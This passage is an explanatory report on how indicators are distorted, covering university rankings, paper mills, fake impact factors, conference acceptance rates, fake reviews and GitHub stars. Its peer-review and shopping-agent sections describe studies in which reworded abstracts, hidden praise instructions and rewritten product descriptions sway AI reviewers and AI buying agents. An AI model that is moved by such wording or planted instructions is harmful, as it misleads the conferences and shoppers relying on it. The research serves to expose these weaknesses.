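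U.S. News withdrew Columbia's rank in July 2022 and placed it 18th that September. The drop from 2nd to 18th does not measure how much the false figures had helped, because Columbia submitted no data for the new edition and U.S. News had to fill the gaps in other ways. Thaddeus could check class sizes because the directory was open to him, but it is harder to find out where a scientist at another university really spends the year.

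### Why the harm can outlast a correction

A ranking can keep an error after its source has corrected it. Clarivate released its latest list of highly cited researchers in November 2026, three months after the 2026 Shanghai ranking. Anyone Clarivate dropped from the new list still counts toward a university's published rank until the next Shanghai ranking, due in August 2027.

Other indicators cover several years. The 2026 ranking counts articles published in *Nature* and *Science* from 2021 to 2025. With a five-year window, an article from 2021 would have counted in every edition since 2022. Removing it now would not change those results unless ShanghaiRanking recalculated them.

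By the time a ranking is corrected, people have already acted on it. A student who chose Columbia partly because it ranked second could not redo that choice after U.S. News withdrew the rank. In 2025 Columbia agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students who argued that the false figures had led them to overpay.

A university's derived score can also change when nothing at the university has changed. Tampere University in Finland reported that its score for highly cited researchers rose slightly, from 6.6 in 2025 to 7.4 in 2026. By the formula above, a single place on Clarivate's list would earn 6.6 points if the leading university had about 230 places and 7.4 if it had 185. Tampere may therefore have had one highly cited researcher in both years, and its score may have risen only because Harvard had fewer places on the list.

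### A risk score for universities

Lokman Meho, the librarian of the American University of Beirut, introduced the Research Integrity Risk Index in 2025 to identify universities whose success in rankings may depend on unreliable research. He told *Nature* that universities like to present themselves as rising stars, but that some may be standing on "statistical quicksand," according to the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*.

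The index originally used the share of a university's papers that publishers had retracted and the share in journals that Scopus or Web of Science had delisted. Meho (2025), in *From Risk to Resilience*, lists self-citation as a third component and plans a fourth, based on how many of a university's researchers were first or corresponding authors of retracted papers.

The research integrity index sorts universities into tiers, the worst of which is "red flag". Science Chronicle's *A research integrity index shining a light* (2025) reports that the number of Indian universities in that tier rose from 7 to 32. The later figure came from a version of the index covering the 1,500 universities that publish the most, so the increase does not show that Indian research had become less honest.

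This index is also a derived measure, and it depends on how diligently other people deal with bad papers. Suppose two universities each publish 10,000 papers, of which 50 are fraudulent. The first investigates thoroughly and gets 40 retracted, a rate of 4 per 1,000. The second investigates little, and publishers retract only 5 of its papers, or 0.5 per 1,000. The first university then looks eight times as risky on this component.

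The opinion piece *Rethinking the RI² Index* (Oman Observer, 2025) raised concerns about basing an integrity score on only two indicators. Adding a third indicator partly addresses this, but two universities with equally fraudulent research could still get very different scores. Meho accepts that the indicators do not cover every aspect of integrity, but defends them as patterns strongly associated with risk.

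The index is already starting to work like a ranking. IPB University advertises that it is the only one of 20 Indonesian universities in the index with "green" status, which means normal variation. *Moroccan Universities Face Research Integrity Concerns in New Global Index* (Moho Amer, 2026) reports how the index rates all 12 Moroccan universities it covers. Meho's own guide is about how a university can improve its standing.

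A university that steers its researchers away from journals with poor editorial standards may improve both its score on the index and its research. But a university could also protect its score by resisting retractions, which would leave false results in the literature. For now the index seems safer as a reason to look into a university than as a score that determines funding or prestige.

Another approach is to penalize bad papers within an existing ranking. India's national ranking did this for retractions in 2025, according to headlines collected in the American University of Beirut's *In the Media*. According to one of them, from *The Hindu*, the penalties barely dented the rankings. Penalties that small give universities little reason either to hide bad papers or to prevent them.

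### From a suspected paper mill to patents and guidelines

Bad papers can also influence documents outside academic research. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) examined nearly 2,000 publications linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, which presented itself as a research group but sold authorship.

| Type of document | Publications it cited | Approximate share of the 2,000 |
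|---|---|---|
| Patents | 480 | 24% |
| Policy documents | 57 | 3% |
| Clinical guidelines | 12 | 0.6% |

It is unclear how closely all of these publications are tied to the network. Retraction Watch reports that each has at least one co-author who lists the network as an affiliation. But an earlier study, *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026), identified only 120 publications that named the network as an affiliation, funder or source of help. Many of the 2,000 may have a looser connection, such as sharing an author with one of those 120, and some may be sound research.

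McIntosh concludes that questionable research is as likely as other research to shape policy, medical guidance and product development. The counts can't establish this without a comparison with similar papers. As a rough comparison, *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024) found that patents had cited 3,026 of 43,091 British dementia papers, or 7%. The 24% for the network's publications is more than three times as high, but the two sets cover different subjects and years.

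The dementia papers that were cited in patents had been cited by an average of 246 other papers, compared with 31 for the rest. Useful research probably attracts both kinds of citation. A high citation count may also make a paper easier for inventors to find, in which case bought citations could lead to genuine ones in patents.

A paper can be cited without affecting a decision. Patents cite earlier work to show what people already knew, so an invention may not depend on a paper that its patent cites. A clinical guideline may mention a study in its introduction but base its recommendations on other evidence. To find out whether a paper mattered, someone has to check whether the conclusion would change without it.

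Researchers in *The BMJ* did this for one step in the process by recalculating meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, without the trials that publishers had since retracted. About 16% of the results gained or lost statistical significance, and about 8% changed direction. According to AusDoc's *Retracted studies ‘contaminate’ 157 clinical practice guidelines, BMJ study finds*, 157 clinical guidelines had used the affected reviews. These findings are stronger evidence of harm than a count of citations, though some of those guidelines would presumably have given the same advice without the retracted trials.

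The cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne and colleagues found that suspect genetics papers inform other research, including clinical trials, though they do not immediately affect patient care, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Publishers had not corrected 97% of the 712 problematic papers the team identified.

The Pharmakon papers have a similar record. Publishers had formally retracted only three by late 2025, more than three years after the scheme became public. McIntosh traced 278 of the authors and found that over 90% had kept publishing and 23% were linked to a grant. These figures do not show who bought authorship, and some of the authors may have contributed real work.

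Retraction does not always stop people from using a paper. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) found that reviews cited paper-mill articles 124 times after those articles had been retracted. A review can take many months to write and publish, so some authors may have finished their search before the retraction. That explanation is less plausible for the 13 citations that came more than 500 days afterward.

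Papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted themselves, but few are. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. About 2.1% cited at least one paper that a publisher had already retracted. Of those that cited exactly one, 0.27% were themselves retracted during the study, compared with 0.035% of papers that cited none. Much of the difference came from the papers' journals and publication years, but the odds were still about three times as high within the same journal and year. Journals could use these citations to decide which papers to check first. The citations would be a poor basis for penalizing authors or universities, since more than 99% of the papers containing them were not retracted.

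### Counterfeit impact factors

A journal can also advertise an impact factor that it made up or bought from a company that imitates Clarivate. This counterfeit indicator adds no false entries to Clarivate's data, and Clarivate can't suppress it because Clarivate never calculated it.

The practice is more than a decade old. *The shocking story of fake journal impact factors and bogus journals* describes five companies, reported in August 2013, that claimed to calculate impact factors but were not registered anywhere.

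Science-Education-Research's *The best way to generate an impressive impact factor* shows how a reader might test an advertised impact factor. Its author calculated that the *Biomedical Journal of Scientific and Technical Research* would need more than 6,000 citations in qualifying journals to reach the impact factor it advertised. Google Scholar seemed to list fewer than 200 citations of any kind. The author estimated that the true impact factor was no higher than about 0.02, but acknowledged that the search might have been mistaken and asked the journal to explain.

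The scale may now be large. A headline in the 5 December edition of Retraction Watch's weekly link digest, *Weekend reads* (2026), gives the number of journals with dubious impact factors as 20,000. That is close to the 22,643 journals for which Clarivate (2026) publishes metrics. The headline does not define "dubious" or explain the count, so it is unclear how many of these impact factors are invented, rather than outdated or genuine scores that journals took from another index and mislabeled.

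Fake impact factors do the most harm when people copy a journal's impact factor from its own website. If a university pays bonuses according to the figures its researchers report, a researcher earns as much for an invented 4.0 as for a real one. The university could prevent this by looking up each figure in Clarivate's reports, but that would not show whether the citations behind a genuine impact factor had been manipulated.

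## Acceptance rates and peer review under automated submission

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. Acceptance is therefore a public indicator of a paper's quality. A hiring committee without time to read a candidate's papers can count how many were accepted at ICLR, one of the field's largest conferences, and rely on the reviewers' judgment. ICLR's organizers call publication an intermediate quality signal for decisions about jobs, tenure and grants, because the impact of research may take years to emerge.

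An acceptance means more if it was hard to get, so people also look at the acceptance rate. But a 25% rate is little evidence that acceptance was hard unless the rejected 75% were serious competition. *Dilution* means adding many weak entries to a pool so that people can infer less from selection.

### How weak papers could help other papers get in

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the ICML conference, argues that someone could use AI agents to submit large numbers of plausible but weak papers to a conference. Reviewers would reject nearly all of them, but the aim would be to improve a few other papers' chances of acceptance. The paper presents this as a possible threat and does not report that anyone has carried it out.

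Suppose a conference receives 10,000 genuine papers and accepts 25% of them, or 2,500. Someone then adds 2,000 weak papers. If the conference still accepts 25% of all submissions, it now has 3,000 places, and if reviewers reject every added paper, all 3,000 go to genuine ones. In general,

rate for genuine papers = target rate × (1 + added papers ÷ genuine papers)

which here gives 25% × (1 + 2,000 ÷ 10,000) = 30%. The conference still reports a rate of 25%, so readers can't tell that it let in 500 papers it would otherwise have rejected.

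Most of the benefit would go to other people who submitted papers. Someone with ten average papers in the pool could expect three acceptances instead of 2.5. Shan and colleagues cite a cost of about $15 per paper for one automated system, so adding 2,000 papers would cost about $30,000. The gain would be larger if all ten papers were close to the cutoff, since the added submissions wouldn't change the outcome for excellent or poor papers. Even so, buying citations looks like a better deal for an individual, because the buyer keeps nearly all the benefit. A business that sells authorship and has hundreds of papers under review would have a stronger motive to submit the extra papers.

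### When the gain disappears

The formula depends on reviewers rejecting almost all of the added papers and on the conference accepting a fixed share of submissions. The table shows the results of changing each assumption, still with 10,000 genuine papers and 2,000 added ones.

| What the conference holds fixed | Share of added papers accepted | Total places | Genuine papers accepted | Rate for genuine papers |
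|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% acceptance rate | 0% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 25% acceptance rate | 12.5% | 3,000 | 2,750 | 27.5% |
| 25% acceptance rate | 25% | 3,000 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 2,500 places | 0% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 2,500 places | 12.5% | 2,500 | 2,250 | 22.5% |

ICLR's experience suggests the second row may be more realistic than the first. About 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author who was qualified to review, and the organizers say many of these clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated work. The organizers rejected a quarter of the group without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. The group also included excellent papers by newcomers, so papers written only as filler might have an even lower acceptance rate. But as AI systems get better at writing papers, reviewers will find the filler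 harder to reject, and the gain for other papers will shrink.

If the number of places is fixed, adding filler can't help the genuine papers, and it hurts them if any filler is accepted. Shan and colleagues therefore suggest that conferences commit in advance to a range for the number of papers they accept. They acknowledge that this could force a conference to reject good work in a strong year. The published rate would also still be misleading, since accepting 2,500 of 12,000 papers gives a rate of 21%, which would make the conference look more selective than before.

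Reviewers have more work in every row of the table. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) assumes a review takes three hours. With three reviews per paper, 2,000 extra papers would take 18,000 hours to review, or about nine years of full-time work for one person.

### Do conferences keep their acceptance rates stable?

Shan and colleagues find that many conferences keep their acceptance rates steady. From 2021 to 2025, the acceptance rate at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, averaged 25.5% with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. Submissions meanwhile grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that submissions to ICLR rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663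 in 2025 while the acceptance rate stayed between 26% and 33%. Acceptance rates vary more at other conferences, with standard deviations of 2.8 points at ICML and 3.2 at AAAI.

Shan and colleagues regard the stability of acceptance rates as an implicit policy. But a conference that never changes its standards will also accept the same share every year if the new papers are about as good as the old ones. The two explanations predict different acceptance rates only when the quality of submissions changes.

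ICLR's latest figures suggest that its organizers don't follow a strict target. Between 2025 and 2026, submissions rose by 68% and acceptances by 45%, so the acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%. If the number of places had been fixed, the rate would have fallen to 19%. The formula would therefore overstate the gain at a conference like this, but there would still be some gain.

The acceptance rate also depends on which papers count as submissions. ICLR (2026) reports a rate of 27.4%, which is 5,355 acceptances divided by all 19,525 submissions, including about 5,000 that their authors withdrew. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the rate was 39%. A filler paper would therefore make the conference look more selective even if its author withdrew it before the decision.

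### Acceptance can lose information without an attack

Rapid growth in submissions can make acceptance a weaker signal of quality, even if nobody intends it. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first-round ratings of five ICLR conferences and simulated which papers would get in if each conference accepted the top 32% by average rating. They define a paper as deserving acceptance if it is in the top 32% by the quality that its reviewers' judgments have in common.

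| Conference | Papers reviewed | Accepted papers that belong | Chance that a top-tenth paper is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 (ratings as of 6 November 2026) | 40,458 | 58.5% | 25% |

Acceptance is still some evidence of a paper's quality. In the 2027 simulation, the median accepted paper is better than 75% of the pool, and the median rejected paper is better than only 38%. But if the same papers went to new reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers would be accepted again.

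In the model, noisier reviews account for only 0.7 points of the 5.4-point drop between 2026 and 2027, while a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper account for the rest. Those two changes coincided with the surge in submissions. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether AI writing tools caused the surge.

The model compares papers only with others in the same year. If the whole pool got weaker, the top 32% would too, and the table would not show it. Any loss from dilution would therefore be in addition to these figures.

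### How much reviewers already use AI

Reviewers who broke ICML's rules on AI in 2026 gave workload as one reason. The conference barred some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The true shares may be higher, because the survey left out people whom the conference had already caught.

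One AI-writing detector classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). These figures are uncertain because detectors can mistake AI editing for AI writing. Gusev's *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that a different detector flagged 39.5% of human-written reviews that a language model had only polished.

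Gusev also measured how often two reviews of the same ICLR paper raise the same problems. The overlap (shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list) rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Pairs of reviews that the detector flagged as AI text overlapped more than unflagged pairs, but overlap rose among unflagged pairs too. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Conferences ask for several reviews partly so that one reviewer's mistake won't decide the outcome, and this works less well if the reviewers rely on similar models. An author who found wording that one model rated favorably might then sway several reviews at once.

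### Raising an AI reviewer's score by rewording the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested how easily wording can sway an AI reviewer. They took 80 papers that two conferences had rejected, half written by people and half by AI. A language model reworded each abstract, which made up only about 3.5% of the paper, and the researchers kept the versions that an AI reviewer scored highest. They left the rest of each paper unchanged. The process cost about $1 and took five minutes for a typical conference paper.

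The experiment tried three styles: keeping the original meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. A paper counted as a success if its average score over eight AI reviews rose by a statistically significant amount. With the best of the three styles, about 38% of papers succeeded. Their scores rose by an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer, and by 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini.

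Those averages exclude the papers that failed. If the other 62% of papers gained nothing, the average gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points for the first model and 0.3 for the second. Trying three styles also gives each paper three chances to pass the test by luck. At a 5% false-positive rate per attempt, up to about 14% of papers could succeed by chance, well below the 38% that did succeed.

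Rewording the abstract succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. It was less effective on 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, succeeding on four with Gemini and one with GPT. Those papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads. Rewording that worked on one model often worked on another, though less reliably. Both main models are small, and the results may not apply to the stronger models a conference might choose for official reviews.

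### Is clearer wording manipulation?

ICLR asks reviewers to score presentation as well as soundness, so an author who makes an abstract easier to understand deserves some credit. NeurIPS even encouraged this in 2026 by offering authors private AI feedback on their papers, which it kept separate from peer review.

In the experiment, however, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the methods and results had not changed. The AI reviewer received the full paper both times, and a careful reader should not find an experiment more sound because the abstract describes it differently. Still, the better abstract may have helped the AI reviewer identify strengths it had missed.

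Li and colleagues assume that human experts would judge the original and reworded papers about equally. Researchers could test this by showing each version to different experts. If the experts scored both versions the same but the AI scored the reworded one higher, the rewording would have exploited a weakness in the AI reviewer. Wang, Li and colleagues caution that a higher score for unchanged science does not by itself show whether the paper was manipulated or just presented more clearly (*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, 2026).

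The exaggerated abstracts are an easier case because they leave readers worse informed. Hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to praise the paper are easier still, since they don't help human readers at all, and AAAI treats them as an ethics violation. A rule against rewording would be much harder to write, because an author who chose an abstract to please an AI reviewer and one who wanted to write clearly could submit the same text.

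### Does an AI review change a human decision?

Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could shift human decisions, but they did not test this. If a conference averaged four ratings and one came from an AI reviewer, a gain of 1.31 points in that rating would raise the average by 0.33. The increase would matter most for borderline papers, but they gained only about 0.75 points when the rewording succeeded, which would raise the average by 0.19.

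*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest official pilot, in which AAAI added one clearly labeled AI review to each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 conference. The system produced all of the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. The reviews included no ratings, so there was no AI score to inflate. In a voluntary survey of committee members, 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. People may not notice when a review has influenced them, though. If even a small share of reviewers change their minds, a reworded abstract could affect some decisions through the AI's written comments.

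AAAI is continuing its pilot of AI reviews for its 2027 conference, again without AI ratings or recommendations. Reviewers see the AI review only after they submit their own, so it doesn't influence their first judgment, but it can still influence the discussion that follows. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-technology conferences, is instead testing a tool that flags possible weaknesses in human reviews, according to its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*.

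In a 2026 experiment, ICML took papers whose authors had agreed to the looser AI policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to reviewers under the ban. It accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed under the looser policy. Average scores were also nearly identical.

This is good evidence that the choice of policy made little difference, but weaker evidence about AI use itself, because many reviewers ignored the ban. A detector classified 59% of sampled reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser policy. If a paper whose reviewers all used AI had a five-point higher chance of acceptance, a 22-point difference in use would change the acceptance rate by only about one point, which is less than this comparison's margin of error of about two points.

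An effect of that size is plausible. Russo Latona and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarize, compared similar borderline papers at ICLR 2024 and found that those with an AI-assisted review were accepted 4.9 percentage points more often. The study inferred which reviewers used AI and did not assign reviewers at random.

NeurIPS designed a more direct test for its 2026 conference. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, use a language model freely, or use one with structured guidance.

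## Customer reviews, star ratings and popularity counts

A conference knows who its reviewers are and can check their qualifications, but a shopping site may know little more about a reviewer than an account name. Shoppers still depend on these reviews. *Fake and misleading reviews*, from the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites a survey in which 89% of people said they use reviews when they research a product or service.

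### How many false reviews it takes

In the simplest system, a product's rating is the average of the stars reviewers give it. The rating can determine whether a shopper sees the product, because many sites let people sort by rating or hide everything below four stars.

Suppose a product has 50 reviews that average 3.8, or 190 stars in total. If the seller adds 17 false five-star reviews, it has 275 stars from 67 reviews, an average of 4.1. In general,

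false five-star reviews needed = existing reviews × (target − current rating) ÷ (5 − target)

which here is 50 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 16.7. A product with 5,000 reviews and the same average would need 1,667. One-star reviews are further from the average, so adding or hiding them has a larger effect.

| Distortion | With 50 reviews | With 5,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Raise 3.8 to 4.1 by adding five-star reviews | 17 | 1,667 |
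| Raise 3.8 to 4.1 by hiding one-star reviews | 5 | 484 |
| Lower a rival's 4.1 to 3.8 by adding one-star reviews | 6 | 536 |

New sellers' scores are the easiest to move, up or down, because they are based on few reviews. Some sites give more weight to recent or verified reviews, which changes how much a single review moves a score, but a score based on few reviews is still easier to shift than one based on many.

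A false jump in a rating is also harder to notice when there are few reviews. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examined 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. About 72% gave five stars and 15% gave one, with a standard deviation of 1.47. If a product's reviews vary that much, the average of 50 honest reviews will typically be off by about 0.2 stars by chance, compared with 0.02 for 5,000 reviews. A rise of 0.3 stars could easily be chance for a new seller with 50 reviews, but would look very strange for an established one with 5,000.

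### Can anyone recognize a machine-written review?

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes a black market in which sellers recruit reviewers through platforms such as Facebook and pay them with free products or commissions. Specialized websites also coordinate people or bots, much as citation mills do for authors. In September 2026, Singapore's consumer regulator accused one provider of selling fake reviews to about 100 businesses. He allegedly used both AI-generated reviews and paid reviewers from Telegram, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). If so, he still needed human reviewers even though AI could write the text, perhaps because their accounts looked more believable.

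In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people in the UK 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and an OpenAI model had written the other half to resemble them. People were right 50.8% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the fake ones to be real. Seven AI models did no better, including the one that had written the fakes.

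People in this experiment were more suspicious of positive reviews and more easily fooled by negative ones. Their instincts were almost no help in spotting fake reviews, although the CMA advises shoppers to trust their instincts and look out for reviews that seem too slick.

The experiment used only 25 fakes, and participants saw the review and the product but nothing about the reviewer's history. A platform can see much more. Trustpilot's systems look for unusual patterns in account behavior, so they might catch a fake review that no reader could identify from its wording.

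### What a removal count can show

Estimates of how many reviews are fake vary widely. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study that estimated at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were fake. The CMA's press release mentions a company's estimate of up to half. Neither is an estimate of how many reviews are machine-written. A person can write a fake review for money, and a real customer can ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest one.

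Software that detects AI text can't easily measure the share of reviews that are machine-written. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reviews are machine-written, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 40 machine-written reviews and about 48 human ones, so the apparent share would be 8.8% instead of 5%. Lerman and colleagues found that studies of detection disagree, partly because they use different data and often test samples that researchers generated themselves.

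Platforms' own reports have another limitation. Trustpilot's transparency reports, as Lerman and colleagues summarize them, show that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake and that automated systems find about 82% of those. Suppose customers submit a million reviews and the site removes 60,000. Very different situations would produce that number:

| Fake reviews submitted | Share of fakes caught | Genuine reviews removed by mistake | Fakes still visible | Share of visible reviews that are fake |
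|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 66,700 | 90% | 0 | 6,700 | 0.7% |
| 120,000 | 50% | 0 | 60,000 | 6% |
| 300,000 | 20% | 0 | 240,000 | 26% |

A removal count shows how much the company took down and, if most removals are correct, gives a minimum for how much abuse people attempted. A shopper needs the figure in the last column, which neither the removal count nor the 82% provides. The 82% describes how Trustpilot found the reviews it removed, not how many it missed.

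Trustpilot's removal rate has also been fairly stable. That could mean that chatbots did not cause a large increase in fake reviews, or that fake reviews increased while the company caught a smaller share of them.

### What happened when better models came out

Lerman and colleagues looked for AI use without classifying individual reviews. They compared reviews from the seven days before and after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released new models or cut prices. Trustpilot labels some reviews as verified, which means it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Verified reviews are harder to fake, so a better or cheaper model should mainly affect the unverified ones.

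After these dates, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to the average verified rating. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for most of the effect, and price cuts for little of it. The companies with the most and the fewest reviews saw the largest changes.

Lerman and colleagues think that some firms may be using AI to attack competitors. Firms have a motive to do this because, by the arithmetic above, six one-star reviews can hurt a small rival as much as 17 five-star reviews would help the firm itself. But Trustpilot may be better at removing self-promotion than attacks, which would leave the attacks more visible. Honest customers could also have used the new models to write complaints.

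The effect is small. Trustpilot received about 8,000 unverified reviews a day in these periods, so if the change applied evenly, there would be about 27 extra one-star reviews a day across the site. This is a minimum, because the method misses AI use that was already routine and any reviews that Trustpilot removed. Lerman and colleagues also expected AI-written reviews to be more alike, but found no significant change in similarity. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that AI affects ratings, and weaker evidence about who is using it and why.

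### Six million suspected fake stars

Popularity counts can be even easier to fake than reviews because they need no text. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users click a star to bookmark a project or show appreciation. Developers consult star counts when choosing software, and investors sometimes do when assessing a startup.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns:

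- **Low activity.** An account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and shows no other activity.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same set of at least ten projects, and each project receives stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days.

A seller who reuses accounts and promises quick delivery will find the second pattern hard to avoid. He and colleagues found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some were on well-known projects that had probably not bought any, since sellers' accounts seem to star popular projects as camouflage. They therefore kept only projects where suspected fakes exceeded 10% of all stars and where, in at least one month, more than 50 suspected fakes made up over half of the new stars. That left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million suspected fake stars.

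The team tested the method on a known malware operation that relied on suspicious stars. The method detected 81% of the operation's projects and 76% of its accounts. It is harder to measure how often the method flags innocent projects. GitHub no longer hosted 90% of the projects the method flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample. This supports the method, but a project can disappear for reasons other than fake stars, such as piracy. The method would also miss anyone who bought fewer than 50 stars.

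Fake stars were a small fraction of all stars but were concentrated in a few places. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six projects that received at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. Most of the projects that later disappeared had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and were probably malware in disguise. One project that remained had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, and contained hidden code that stole cryptocurrency.

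#### Do bought stars bring lasting attention?

A study by He and colleagues tracked how many real stars projects gained after receiving fake ones. A 1% increase in fake stars in one month was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times the increase associated with fake stars. From the third month on, however, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.04% fewer new real stars.

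Fake stars may not have caused the later decline, since a developer who buys stars may also neglect the project. The data can't rule this out, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A similar pattern may hold for reviews. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports on a George Mason University study suggesting that businesses can lose customers' trust by using fake positive reviews.

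Bought stars look like a poor investment mainly for people who want lasting users. For others, a short boost can be enough. About 84% of the projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days, so malware has done its damage long before two months pass. A founder who needs to impress an investor this week may not care how many stars the project has next year.

#### Downloads and sales ranks

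A download count can be inflated much like a star count, because a program can download the same file repeatedly. He et al. checked whether software with fake stars found real users, though they did not measure inflated downloads. They matched 738 published packages to the suspected projects. About 70% of these packages had no other published package that depended on them, so their high star counts were a poor guide to adoption.

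Sales ranks are more expensive to inflate because each fake sale costs money, but AI can still change which books reach the top. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes work by Chakrabarty and colleagues on 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon. Books with substantial detected AI text took top positions from books with none, and none of the books with AI text carried a disclosure. If readers chose to buy those books, the rank still measures sales correctly, so this isn't manipulation. But a reader who treats a high rank as a sign of a human author's skill would be mistaken. These findings depend on AI detectors, whose accuracy varies with how a writer used AI.

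### When an AI agent reads the rating

AI agents can also rely on ratings themselves. In November 2026 Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK, and the CMA (2026) expects similar products to follow within months. Trustpilot argues that AI-assisted shopping makes reviews matter beyond review sites, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Trustpilot has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but experiments support part of it.

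In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that showed an AI agent eight products in two rows of four. They asked the agent to choose something suitable for a typical person. Across thousands of trials per model, they randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, so any consistent shift in the agent's choices came from those changes.

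The table shows what would happen to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for review counts and position follow from the paper's statistical model.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
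| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

For all three models, a rating increase of 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of being chosen more than doubling its number of reviews did. If the same relationship held for a rise of 0.3 stars, the 17 false reviews in the earlier example would raise the product's chance from 10% to 33% with Claude, 57% with GPT-4.1 and 36% with Gemini. These figures are only rough estimates, because a 0.3-star rise is larger than the changes the paper reports directly. An endorsement such as "Overall Pick" could add to the effect if a platform awards it partly based on ratings.

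However, the agents judged quality inconsistently. In a separate test, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Agents also favored certain positions on the page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

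Sellers may be able to exploit such preferences without false reviews. Allouah and colleagues showed a second AI agent how often the shopping agents chose each competing product, then had it rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Only one in four rewrites had a significant effect, but the largest gain was almost 24 points.

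These models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. The paper has no human comparison group, so it does not show whether agents are easier to sway than people, who also favor products near the top of a page. The agents saw only the average rating and the number of reviews. An agent that read the reviews might discount a suspicious score, though the models that Meng and colleagues tested could not identify fake reviews from the text.

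### Fake-review law and its enforcement

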